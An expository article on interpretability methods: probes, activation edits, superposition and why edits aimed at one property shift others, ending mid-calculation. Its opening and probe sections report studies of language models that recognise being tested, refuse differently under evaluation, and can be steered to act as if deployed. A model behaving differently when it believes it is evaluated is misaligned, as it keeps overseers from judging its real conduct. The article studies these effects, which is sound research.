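# Entangled representations: why one activation vector can carry information about several properties at once

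## Activation vectors, probes and interventions

For every token of a text (a word or a piece of a word), each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single vector can carry information about a sentence's grammar, topic, tone and other properties. To find out which of these properties the model relies on, researchers often change the vector while the model runs and see what happens to the output. This is harder when two properties are entangled, meaning that the available edits to one also change the information the vector carries about the other.

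Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. It sometimes includes a remark that the prompt looks like a test, and the models tend to refuse harmful requests more often when it does. If a researcher edits a model's vectors to suppress this signal of being tested and refusals drop, the signal may have been driving the refusals. But the edit may also have weakened refusal directly, in which case the signal may have had little to do with the drop. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, point out that earlier experiments of this kind fit both explanations.

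Feng and colleagues identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and sentences that do not. Fixing 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity nearly eliminated the models' remarks about being tested, reducing the rate from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4% across several models and benchmarks. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals also fell. On a set of questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the edit, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the same number of random neurons were fixed. Missing remarks cannot explain that drop. When the researchers repeated the edit but preserved the part of each layer's output that promotes refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned. They attribute only 4–10% of the fall in refusals to the missing remarks, with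 a margin of error that includes zero. The remaining 39–47% combines the effect of a weaker unspoken signal of being tested with that of every other internal change, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on the effect of the unspoken signal.

### The model in two parts

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process all the tokens of a text in parallel. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) splits such a model in two at a chosen layer and token position. The upstream part turns the input $s$ into a vector $h(s)$ of $d$ real numbers. The downstream part turns $h(s)$ into the output, usually a probability for each possible next token. An edit is any function that takes a vector of length $d$ and returns another. The downstream part then processes the edited vector instead of $h(s)$.

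The cut simplifies a real transformer slightly. The layers above the cut also receive the vectors at other token positions, and attention heads, which move information between positions, may use those vectors to restore information that an edit removed at this position.

The vector at the cut is usually the value of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this name to the running total that a transformer keeps at each position:

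$$h_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell$$

Here $e$ is the token's initial embedding, and each $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Each layer takes its input from the total through a linear map and adds its output to the total, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The total has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Researchers look for properties in directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries of the activation vector, rather than in single entries. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that interact with it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect entry 512, for example, to represent grammatical number. A vector may even represent more properties than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

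### What a probe can show

Suppose the property of interest, $Z$, is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A researcher can run the model on a few thousand sentences, store $h(s)$ for each, label the sentences, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Such a classifier is a probe. The simplest kind is linear:

$$g_Z(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each label, and the dot product of a row with $h$ is that label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. With two labels, only the difference between the rows matters, so the probe measures how far $h$ lies along one direction.

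During training, the researcher keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only $W$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in training.

A low loss on those sentences establishes something definite. The information that the vectors carry about $Z$ is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about it:

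$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about a property $Z$ before seeing the activation vector $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. As Harding explains, a probe's expected loss can never be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the information the vectors carry about $Z$. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number. Strictly, this applies to all the vectors the model produces over a range of inputs, taken together, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it.

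This evidence doesn't show whether the downstream part of the model uses the information. One reason is that a powerful probe may compute something the model does not. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case, in which a language model is trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but much of what it produces reflects its own training. Linear probes reduce this danger but miss anything the model encodes nonlinearly, so the failure of one probe is poor evidence that information is absent, as Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models*.

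A probe can also succeed by detecting another property that correlates with the intended one. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA's activation vectors to separate true from false statements. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Yetman replies that such a probe still provides correlational information about truth, if only through the other property. That is correct, but a researcher who then edits the vector along the probe's direction will be editing that other property.

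Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show how much a probe's output can differ from a model's behaviour. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between the resulting vectors to get a direction. A difference of averages is a common substitute for a trained $W$. They then scored new prompts by how far their vectors lay along this direction. In all six open models they tried, the score at the best layer separated ordinary chat prompts from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the score puts a random pair, one prompt of each kind, in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. Benchmark questions also differ from chat in style and subject, and the score may reflect those differences instead.

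The score was almost useless for predicting whether a model would write that it was being tested. The rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value and was mostly no stronger than for a random direction. This may be partly because such remarks were rare, with at least 93.9% of each model's answers containing none. In the four models where the experimenters pushed the vectors along the same direction, remarks about testing became more frequent or more explicit, so a direction can influence a behaviour it barely predicts, and detecting that influence requires an intervention.

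### Three kinds of edit

The first kind removes a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, the edit

$$h \mapsto (I - vv^\top)h$$

subtracts from $h$ its component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ as it was. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$ the result is $(0, 4)$. Erasure methods typically work by projections of this sort, often along several directions. *LIBERTy* (2026), a framework for comparing explanations of model behaviour, includes a method that takes the difference between a model's predictions before and after erasure as the effect of the erased concept. The developers applied that method only to a dataset on detecting diseases, where a symptom can simply be absent. For gender or occupation, they argue, there is no "absent" value for the edit to produce, and erasure is ill-defined.

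Feng and colleagues used the same formula for the opposite purpose, to protect the refusal direction $\hat r$, which separates refused prompts from answered ones. Their neuron edit changes a layer's output by $\Delta$. They applied $(I - \hat r\hat r^\top)\Delta$ instead, so that the change had no component along $\hat r$.

Steering, the second kind of edit, adds a vector:

$$h \mapsto h + \alpha v$$

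The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, added such a vector to make a model behave under evaluation as it would in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues found that large values of $\alpha$ degraded their models generally and made one return empty answers.

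A clearer result comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. According to Yetman, Nanda and colleagues found directions for the state of each square, added a vector that flipped a square from one player to the other, and saw the model's predicted moves change to match the altered board. This effect is much more specific than a drop in refusals, because it is the change one would expect if the direction carried the state of that square.

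The third kind substitutes the vector from another input:

$$h(s) \mapsto h(s')$$

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation vector with one the model produced for another input. A suitable pair of inputs, from Harding, is "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and the same sentence with "he". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence, stores the vector at the chosen layer and position, and inserts it while the model processes the first. If the answer to "Who was unwell?" switches from the patient to the doctor, something in the vector caused the change. Because the model itself produced the new vector, the later part of the model receives nothing unusual, at least at that position. But the vector carries over every difference in how the model treats the two sentences, and outside such simple pairs it is hard to find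 inputs that differ in only one property. Variants replace only part of the vector, or use an average over many inputs as the new value, as Feng and colleagues did with the neurons they studied.

### Vehicle, content and representation

All three formulas act on numbers, while the hypotheses researchers want to test are about properties such as grammatical number, truth or being under evaluation. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that carries information, from the content, which is what the information is about. Here the vehicle is the vector or some direction in it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input such as positive sentiment. The confusion matters for editing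 because one vehicle can have several contents, so an experimenter may know exactly how an edit changed the vehicle without knowing which contents it changed.

"Representation" also has two meanings. In machine learning it often means any internal state between input and output, and in that sense every activation vector is a representation by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for an internal state that stands in for a property and carries information about it that helps explain how the system does what it does. Yetman illustrates the narrower sense with a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the street layout and the ink available at the factory that printed it. A driver navigating by the map relies only on the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink.

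Harding proposes three criteria for the narrower sense, relative to a task that the model performs. Information requires that the model's vectors for the task's inputs carry information about the property. Use requires that the model use this information to perform the task. Misrepresentation requires that a vector could, in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input. In Harding's example of misrepresentation, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

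Yetman accepts conditions similar to the first two but rejects the third, misrepresentation, which Harding includes to explain a system's failures. Yetman replies that error and failure need not go together. A driver whose map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly can still cross Toronto by keeping to the highways. Harding could answer that the side streets play no part in that task, but Yetman thinks a general account of representation should not depend on single tasks in this way.

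Entanglement causes trouble mainly for the criterion of use. To test this criterion, researchers reduce the information that a vector carries about a property and check whether the model's performance suffers as expected. The drop in performance shows that the model uses that information only if the edit leaves the vector otherwise unchanged. Harding's control condition therefore requires that probes for other properties give approximately the same predictions before and after the edit. The plain neuron edit that Feng and colleagues tried first would probably fail this condition for refusal, because it shifted the layers' output along the direction that a refusal probe would measure.

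## Why one vector carries information about several properties

A vector can carry information about two properties, such as whether a prompt looks like a test and whether it calls for a refusal, for at least four reasons. These reasons differ in how far any edit could separate the two properties. Comparing them first requires an exact definition of what it means for a vector to carry information.

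### Information as a change in probability

The formula used so far, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, averages over all the inputs a model might receive. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines correlational information one state at a time. An item's being in state $F$ carries correlational information about something else's being in state $G$ if and only if

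$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Suppose half of all sentences have plural subjects, but 90% of the sentences whose vectors fall in a certain cluster do. Knowing that a sentence's vector is in the cluster raises the probability of a plural subject from 0.5 to 0.9, so being in the cluster carries correlational information about grammatical number. A state that lowered the probability would also carry such information.

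The two definitions agree on whether there is any information, because $I(Z;h)$ is zero exactly when no state of the vector changes the probability of any value of the property. They can disagree widely about how much there is, because $I(Z;h)$ is an average and can be small when vectors indicate a property strongly but rarely. If half of all sentences land in the cluster, and only 10% of the remaining sentences have plural subjects, then $I(Z;h)$ is about 0.53 bits. If only one sentence in a hundred lands there, with plurals still making up half of the total, $I(Z;h)$ falls to about 0.005 bits, even though landing in the cluster still raises the probability of a plural subject from 0.5 to 0.9.

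Shea adds that a system can exploit such information only if, over some range of cases, the state consistently raises or consistently lowers the property's probability for a single underlying reason. In his example, a shade of green marks a harmful bacterium on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

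For a language model, the range of cases is a range of texts. Harding argues that a probe that succeeds on unseen inputs meets Shea's condition, because generalising to new cases is a sign that a correlation holds for a single reason. That seems right as long as the unseen inputs resemble the old ones. The probes that separated true from false statements also did well on unseen statements, but not once "not" was added to them.

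### One vector, many decoders

Mutual information makes sense only for something that varies. If we treat a single vector $h(s)$ as the only value $h$ can take, observing it doesn't reduce uncertainty about $Z$, so the mutual information is zero. Harding therefore ties a vector's information to a pattern $h(D)$, the set of all vectors the model produces for the inputs of a task $D$, and to a way of decoding that pattern, such as a successful probe.

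Her measure of the information that one vector carries about $Z$, relative to a probe $g_Z$, is the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

$$-H(g_Z(h(s))) = \sum_{z} p_z \log_2 p_z$$

Here $p_z$ is the probability the probe gives to label $z$. If the probe gives "plural" 0.88 and "singular" 0.12, the vector scores −0.53 bits. The maximum score is 0, when the probe gives one label a probability of 1. With two labels, the minimum is −1, when the probe gives each label 0.5. A second probe that also succeeds across the whole pattern might give 0.6 and 0.4 for the same vector, which would score −0.97 relative to that probe.

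The measure ignores whether the prediction is correct, so a vector scores just as high when the probe confidently predicts the wrong number from it as when the probe confidently predicts the right one. This makes the measure compatible with Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, since misrepresentation would appear as a confident error.

The choice of decoder also matters when a property depends on the whole pattern. Suppose a vector has two entries, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether their signs match. The vector determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit, but the linear probe with the lowest loss predicts a probability of one half for every vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds a general theory around this gap, defining information as the reduction in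 uncertainty available to an observer with limited computing power. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that, for linear observers, a vector may hold a great deal of total information about a property but very little usable information.

A network's layers can increase the usable information in a vector, although no processing can increase the vector's mutual information with the input. In the example, a layer that multiplied the two entries would raise the usable information from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues see this as consistent with deep networks extracting more informative features layer by layer.

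If the decoder can be any function, a prompt's last-token vector carries information about every property of the prompt, as long as no other prompt has the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. They treat the distance between two prompts' vectors as a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with zero volume, and random initialisation followed by gradient descent has zero probability of landing in that set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, and more than 343 billion closely related pairs in each of two, and found no pair with identical vectors.

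It follows that the last vector carries complete information about every property the prompt determines, including its topic and its number of commas. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, the information is still there. This is correct, but it doesn't show how hard the information is to extract. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, but it needed the vectors at every position. They leave finding an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

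So in a model that processes its whole prompt, some properties must share a vector. But this doesn't explain why simple decoders, of the kind later layers might plausibly apply, can recover so many properties from the same vector.

### Separate directions

The least troublesome reason is that a long list of numbers has room for many properties side by side. Suppose that each property $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and that the vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

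$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

The number $x_i$ is the value of the property for this input. A decoder that takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ gets

$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j$$

The first term is the value to be decoded, scaled by a constant. The sum that follows is the interference, which is the contribution of all the other properties. If the directions are mutually perpendicular, every dot product in that sum is zero, and the decoder can read each property as though the others were absent. For "The dogs barked", a model might encode the plural subject and the past tense in the same vector along perpendicular directions.

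A space of $d$ dimensions has $d$ perpendicular directions, and a linear probe for a property with $C$ possible values needs at most $C - 1$ of them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the residual-stream vectors of two open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The probes covered 12 properties, including a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, the kind of entity it names and how common it is. To correct for probes memorising a label for each word, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. The remaining score usually rose throughout the models' training.

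Pythia-1B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, more than enough for twelve such properties to have directions at right angles to each other. But Wang and colleagues trained each probe separately, and a probe can do well even if its directions overlap with another's. Their results show that many properties can be read from the same vectors, but don't establish whether the properties' directions are at right angles.

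### More properties than dimensions

Language involves far more than a few thousand properties. A model may store information about a particular village, a minor chemist and a discontinued brand of soap, and a vector doesn't have enough dimensions to give every such item its own perpendicular direction. Superposition, in which the directions overlap, began as a hypothesis about how networks represent more properties than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstration of it in small artificial networks.

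Their network receives a list of feature values $x$, compresses it with a matrix $W$, and tries to restore it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the features' directions. The bias $b$ shifts every reading up or down, and the ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers gave the network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When every feature was usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

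The pentagon works only because features that aren't neighbours are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31 if each has length one. When a single feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31 and the two features opposite have readings of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, a slight negative bias reduces the small positive ones, and slightly longer directions offset the bias's effect on the active feature's reading. But when two features that aren't neighbours are both active with value 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62, so the network would restore the wrong feature.

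Many features of language are rare. Elhage and colleagues guess, for example, that some of their own names occur in fewer than one in a million tokens, yet language models recognise them. Two such names will hardly ever appear in the same passage, so an overlap between their directions causes few errors. There is also room for many directions that overlap only slightly, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

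A network still doesn't represent every feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models with 1,000 features, in which more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. The lengths clustered near zero and one, so the networks mostly either dropped a feature or kept it.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to appear in real networks, but they were much less sure that the neat geometry would. One obvious difference is that the features in their basic experiments were independent of each other, unlike the properties of real text.

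### Properties that go together in the text

Toxic comments tend to be negative in sentiment. As an invented example, suppose half of a set of comments are toxic, and 90% of the toxic comments are negative but only 30% of the others are. A vector that encoded toxicity perfectly but had no direction for sentiment would still carry about 0.3 bits of information on sentiment. The correlation in the text is enough to produce this, even when the vector has enough dimensions to represent the two properties separately.

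A correlation can also affect which directions a network uses for the two properties. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, features that occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, their directions lay side by side. With the least room, the network combined two features $a$ and $b$ into a single direction representing $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded the difference between them. If toxicity and negativity merged in this way, the vector would represent only general unpleasantness, and no decoder could tell a sad letter from an equally unpleasant insult.

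Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, ran a similar experiment on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia, then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each feature was the presence of one word. Under strong compression, words that occur together got overlapping directions, and the overlap was useful. If a chunk contains "December", the overlap raises the reading for "Christmas", which is quite likely to be there too.

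The twelve months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. When a chunk of text mentions every month, their positive and negative contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly indicate that the word is present.

"Beatles" is a more extreme case. A network given this word alone could barely restore it. On ordinary chunks, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether the word was present, and the same was true of the surnames of the band's members. In 81% of the chunks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. The compressed vector carried information about "Beatles" largely by carrying information about the words that tend to appear with it.

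How much the directions overlapped depended on the network as well as the text. Clusters of related words faded as the researchers enlarged the compressed vector from 200 to 800 numbers. The clusters came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, because overlapping solutions need smaller weights. In a still larger vector, the directions for the months became perpendicular, but those for the Roman numerals did not. This fits the order of preference that Elhage and colleagues found. It also means that correlation in the text is, by itself, a poor guide to whether two properties share a direction.

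Correlations in the inputs seem to determine which directions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models under each of several conditions and checked whether the same pairs of classes ended up close together in all ten. The average correlation between two models' arrangements was about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when they were correlated across all the classes. If this holds for language models, two models trained on similar text should have similar overlaps between properties. Finding the same overlap in both would therefore be only weak evidence that the properties are related in any way beyond their correlation in the text.

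All these networks are tiny, and storing a list of words is much simpler than predicting text. However, Prieto and colleagues do reproduce two patterns that other researchers had found in real language models, the arrangement of months in a circle and the clustering of related features. The older view of overlap as mere noise did not explain these patterns.

Correlations of this sort hold in some texts and fail in others, so Shea's range of cases matters here. Medical reports, for example, contain a lot of bad news but few insults. Braun's (2025) thesis on steering, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", where the word "idiot" suggests toxicity but the context shows that it was a joke. A vector that carried information about sentiment only through its correlation with toxicity would mislead a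 decoder on both kinds of text.

### Entailment

Every poodle is a dog, so $P(\text{dog} \mid \text{poodle})$ is 1 in any collection of text. Suppose a model reads about poodles, beagles, Siamese cats and Persian cats equally often. A vector that identifies the breed carries two bits of information about it, and one of those bits is whether the animal is a dog or a cat. But a vector can identify an animal as a dog without identifying its breed.

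Entailment guarantees that the information is present, but a simple decoder may still be unable to read it. If a model placed its four breeds at equal intervals along a line, in the order poodle, Siamese, beagle, Persian, a linear probe with a constant term for each label could tell all four apart. But a linear probe for whether the animal is a dog or a cat would fail, because no single cut would separate the two groups. A model that produces sensible text about dogs in general presumably uses a more convenient arrangement, such as a common direction for dogs plus a smaller one for each breed.

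Shea discusses a similar case in ALCOVE, a small network that learns to sort objects into two categories. Each node in its middle layer responds to one familiar object. When a node is active, the object is more likely to have certain visual features, to be that particular object, to belong to category A, and to be put in box A by the network. Because each object belongs to a fixed category, a node that carries information about the object also carries some about its category. Which of these correlations determines what the node represents is a separate question, which Shea answers by looking at how the network performs its task.

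### Correlated properties and shared vehicles

Harding warns against confusing a correlation between two properties with their having the same vehicle. Correlated properties can have different vehicles, and a single vehicle can carry information about two uncorrelated properties, such as a syntactic property and a semantic one.

Her vehicle is the whole pattern of vectors at one place in the model. On that reading, any two properties that probes can decode at that place share a vehicle. For someone who edits along directions it is more useful to take a direction as the vehicle and to count two properties as sharing one when their directions overlap. Harding's distinction then gives four possibilities:

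| | Perpendicular directions | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated in the text** | The presence of "January" and of "February", in a network with plenty of room | The presence of "December" and of "Christmas", in a network with little room |
| **Uncorrelated in the text** | Whether the subject is plural and whether the verb is in the past tense, if the model gives each its own direction | A mention of a minor chemist and a mention of a small village, stored like neighbouring corners of the pentagon |

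The examples in the upper row come from the networks of Prieto and colleagues, and those in the lower row illustrate what the theory allows. A researcher who checks only the text would worry about January and February, which that network represents separately, and would overlook the chemist and the village. A researcher who measures only the angle between two directions would miss the case in which a vector encodes toxicity alone and carries information about sentiment purely through the correlation. Entailed properties always belong in the upper row if both values occur in the text, but they need not each have their own direction.

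Whether two properties are entangled depends on which edits are available and what each edit changes, so neither the row nor the column determines it.

### Polysemantic neurons and disentanglement

Entanglement is different from polysemanticity, a similar-sounding idea from neighbouring research. A polysemantic neuron is a single neuron that responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for entries that the architecture makes special, usually because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such entries, so it has no polysemantic neurons, but the properties it represents can be as entangled as anywhere else.

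Neurons can be polysemantic without the properties they encode being entangled. Suppose two neurons encode grammatical number along the direction $(1, 1)$ and tense along $(1, -1)$. Each neuron responds to both properties, so each is polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so the sum of the two activities gives grammatical number, the difference gives tense, and an edit along either direction leaves the other reading unchanged. Conversely, a neuron for the merged feature $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ might appear to have a single, clear meaning even though two properties are inseparable in it. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons inevitable because it involves more features than neurons.

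In representation learning, disentanglement is the goal of training a model, often an image generator, so that each entry of its internal vector corresponds to one factor, such as an object's rotation or the lighting. Entanglement, as used here, concerns the edits available in an existing model. Two properties can be unentangled in this sense even if they don't each correspond to a single entry.

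Unlabelled data alone cannot secure disentanglement. Suppose that two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, both following the standard normal distribution, generate some images through a function $x = G(z_1, z_2)$. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u$ and $v$ are also independent and normally distributed. A second function that recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ from $u$ and $v$ and then applies $G$ produces the same images with the same frequency. So no number of images is enough to tell whether a model has learned rotation and lighting or two even mixtures of them. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that any two or more independent, continuous factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on every old one and the distribution of the data stays the same.

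A researcher therefore needs either labels or an assumption about the factors. One can assume, for example, that the factors are rarely active. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are usually zero, then $u$ and $v$ are zero less often, because each is active whenever either factor is. A search for the sparsest description would then favour the original factors. Researchers studying superposition rely on the same idea when they look for many rarely active directions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition is one reason disentanglement has proved difficult, since disentanglement researchers often assume a few important factors, while real data may depend on a great many rare ones.

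Labels are the more direct remedy, and developers can now supply them in bulk. The company Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to route its predictions through those concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such models become more disentangled as they grow. They mean that the labelled concepts become more separate from an extra channel that holds everything the labels miss, which could happen without any two labelled concepts moving further apart. Even perfect labels would be of limited help for some pairs of concepts, such as "poodle" and "dog", because every text labelled "poodle" is also about a dog.

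## How an edit aimed at one property changes the others

The side effects of an edit are easiest to calculate for a linear readout, which is the dot product $w \cdot h$ of the activation vector $h$ with fixed weights $w$. One example is a linear probe's score for a label. Another is the input to a neuron in the next layer, apart from a constant and the normalisation that most transformers apply first.

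### The effect on a linear readout

Let $w$ be the readout for a property $Y$, and suppose a researcher makes an edit aimed at another property, $Z$. Steering along a direction $v$ changes the reading of $Y$ by

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) - w\cdot h = \alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

Projecting out a unit vector $u$ changes it by

$$w\cdot\big(h-(u\cdot h)\,u\big) - w\cdot h = -(w\cdot u)(u\cdot h)$$

Steering along $u$ or projecting out $u$ leaves the reading of $Y$ unchanged on every input only if the readout direction is perpendicular to $u$. Otherwise, steering shifts the reading by the same amount on every input, while projection shifts it most on the inputs whose vectors have the largest components along $u$ in magnitude.

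Take $h = (2, 1)$, and let $u = (1, 0)$ be the direction for $Z$. The table gives the reading of $Y$ for two possible readouts:

| | Vector | Reading with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ | Reading with $w = (0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After projecting out $u$ | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| After adding $3u$ | (5, 1) | 3.8 | 1.0 |

With the first readout, an edit meant to change only $Z$ either cuts the reading of $Y$ by 60% or nearly doubles it, while with the second readout, the reading of $Y$ doesn't change.

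### When two probes interfere

Each row of a probe's matrix is the readout for one label, and the matrix's row space is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. Projecting out the row space of $W_Z$ sets every score of the $Z$ probe to zero, so the probe gives each label the same probability. The projection leaves the $Y$ probe's scores unchanged on every input exactly when each row of $W_Y$ is perpendicular to each row of $W_Z$.

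Harding instead says that the projection can affect $Y$ when the two row spaces share a direction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because in the example the row spaces are two lines that meet only at the origin, and the reading of $Y$ still fell from 2.0 to 0.8.

A linear edit can set the $Z$ probe's scores to zero and preserve the $Y$ probe's scores only if the two probes' row spaces have no direction in common. If they share a direction, the edit would have to set the reading along it to zero and also leave that reading unchanged. If they share none, a suitable edit exists, but it usually has to be an oblique projection, which moves the vector at an angle to the $Z$ probe's row space. In the example, the direction $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting $2.5v$ from $(2, 1)$ gives $(0, 2.5)$, where the reading of $Z$ is zero and the reading of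 $Y$ is still $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2.0$.

However, the second entry is now $h_2 + 0.75h_1$, which contains the old reading of $Z$, and a newly trained probe may well find it there. An edit that stops one probe from detecting a property can simply move the information to where that probe doesn't detect it.

In superposition, some overlap is unavoidable. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* with three independent properties in a plane. At best, the lines along their directions are 60 degrees apart. Any two unit directions then have a dot product of 0.5 in absolute value, so projecting out one property changes the reading of each of the others by half the amount removed.

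In a larger space the unavoidable part can be tiny. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, at least one pair has a dot product of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

in absolute value. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.015. So counting properties proves that edits have side effects but gives no reason to expect large ones. Large ones are more likely between properties that go together in the text, whose directions may overlap far more than the bound requires.

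An edit preserves a linear readout exactly only if it moves the activation vector perpendicular to that readout's direction. If the activation space has $d$ dimensions and the protected readouts include $d$ linearly independent ones, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so any edit changes at least one.

### Perpendicular directions, correlated properties

Perpendicular directions don't solve the problem if the properties are correlated. Suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree on 90% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. The model stores them as separate coordinates, $h = (Z, Y)$.

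Zeroing the first entry, which is dedicated to $Z$, gives $(0, Y)$. This preserves $Y$ perfectly, but it also leaves most of the information about $Z$ in place, because guessing that $Z$ equals $Y$ is right 90% of the time.

To stop a linear probe from exploiting this, the edit also has to remove the covariance between $Y$'s entry and $Z$. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

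$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E[AB] - E[A]\,E[B]$$

Here $E$ is the average over inputs. The part of $Y$ that a linear function of $Z$ can predict is $0.8Z$, and subtracting it gives $(0,\; Y - 0.8Z)$. There are four possible cases:

| $Y$ | $Z$ | Share of inputs | Second entry after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

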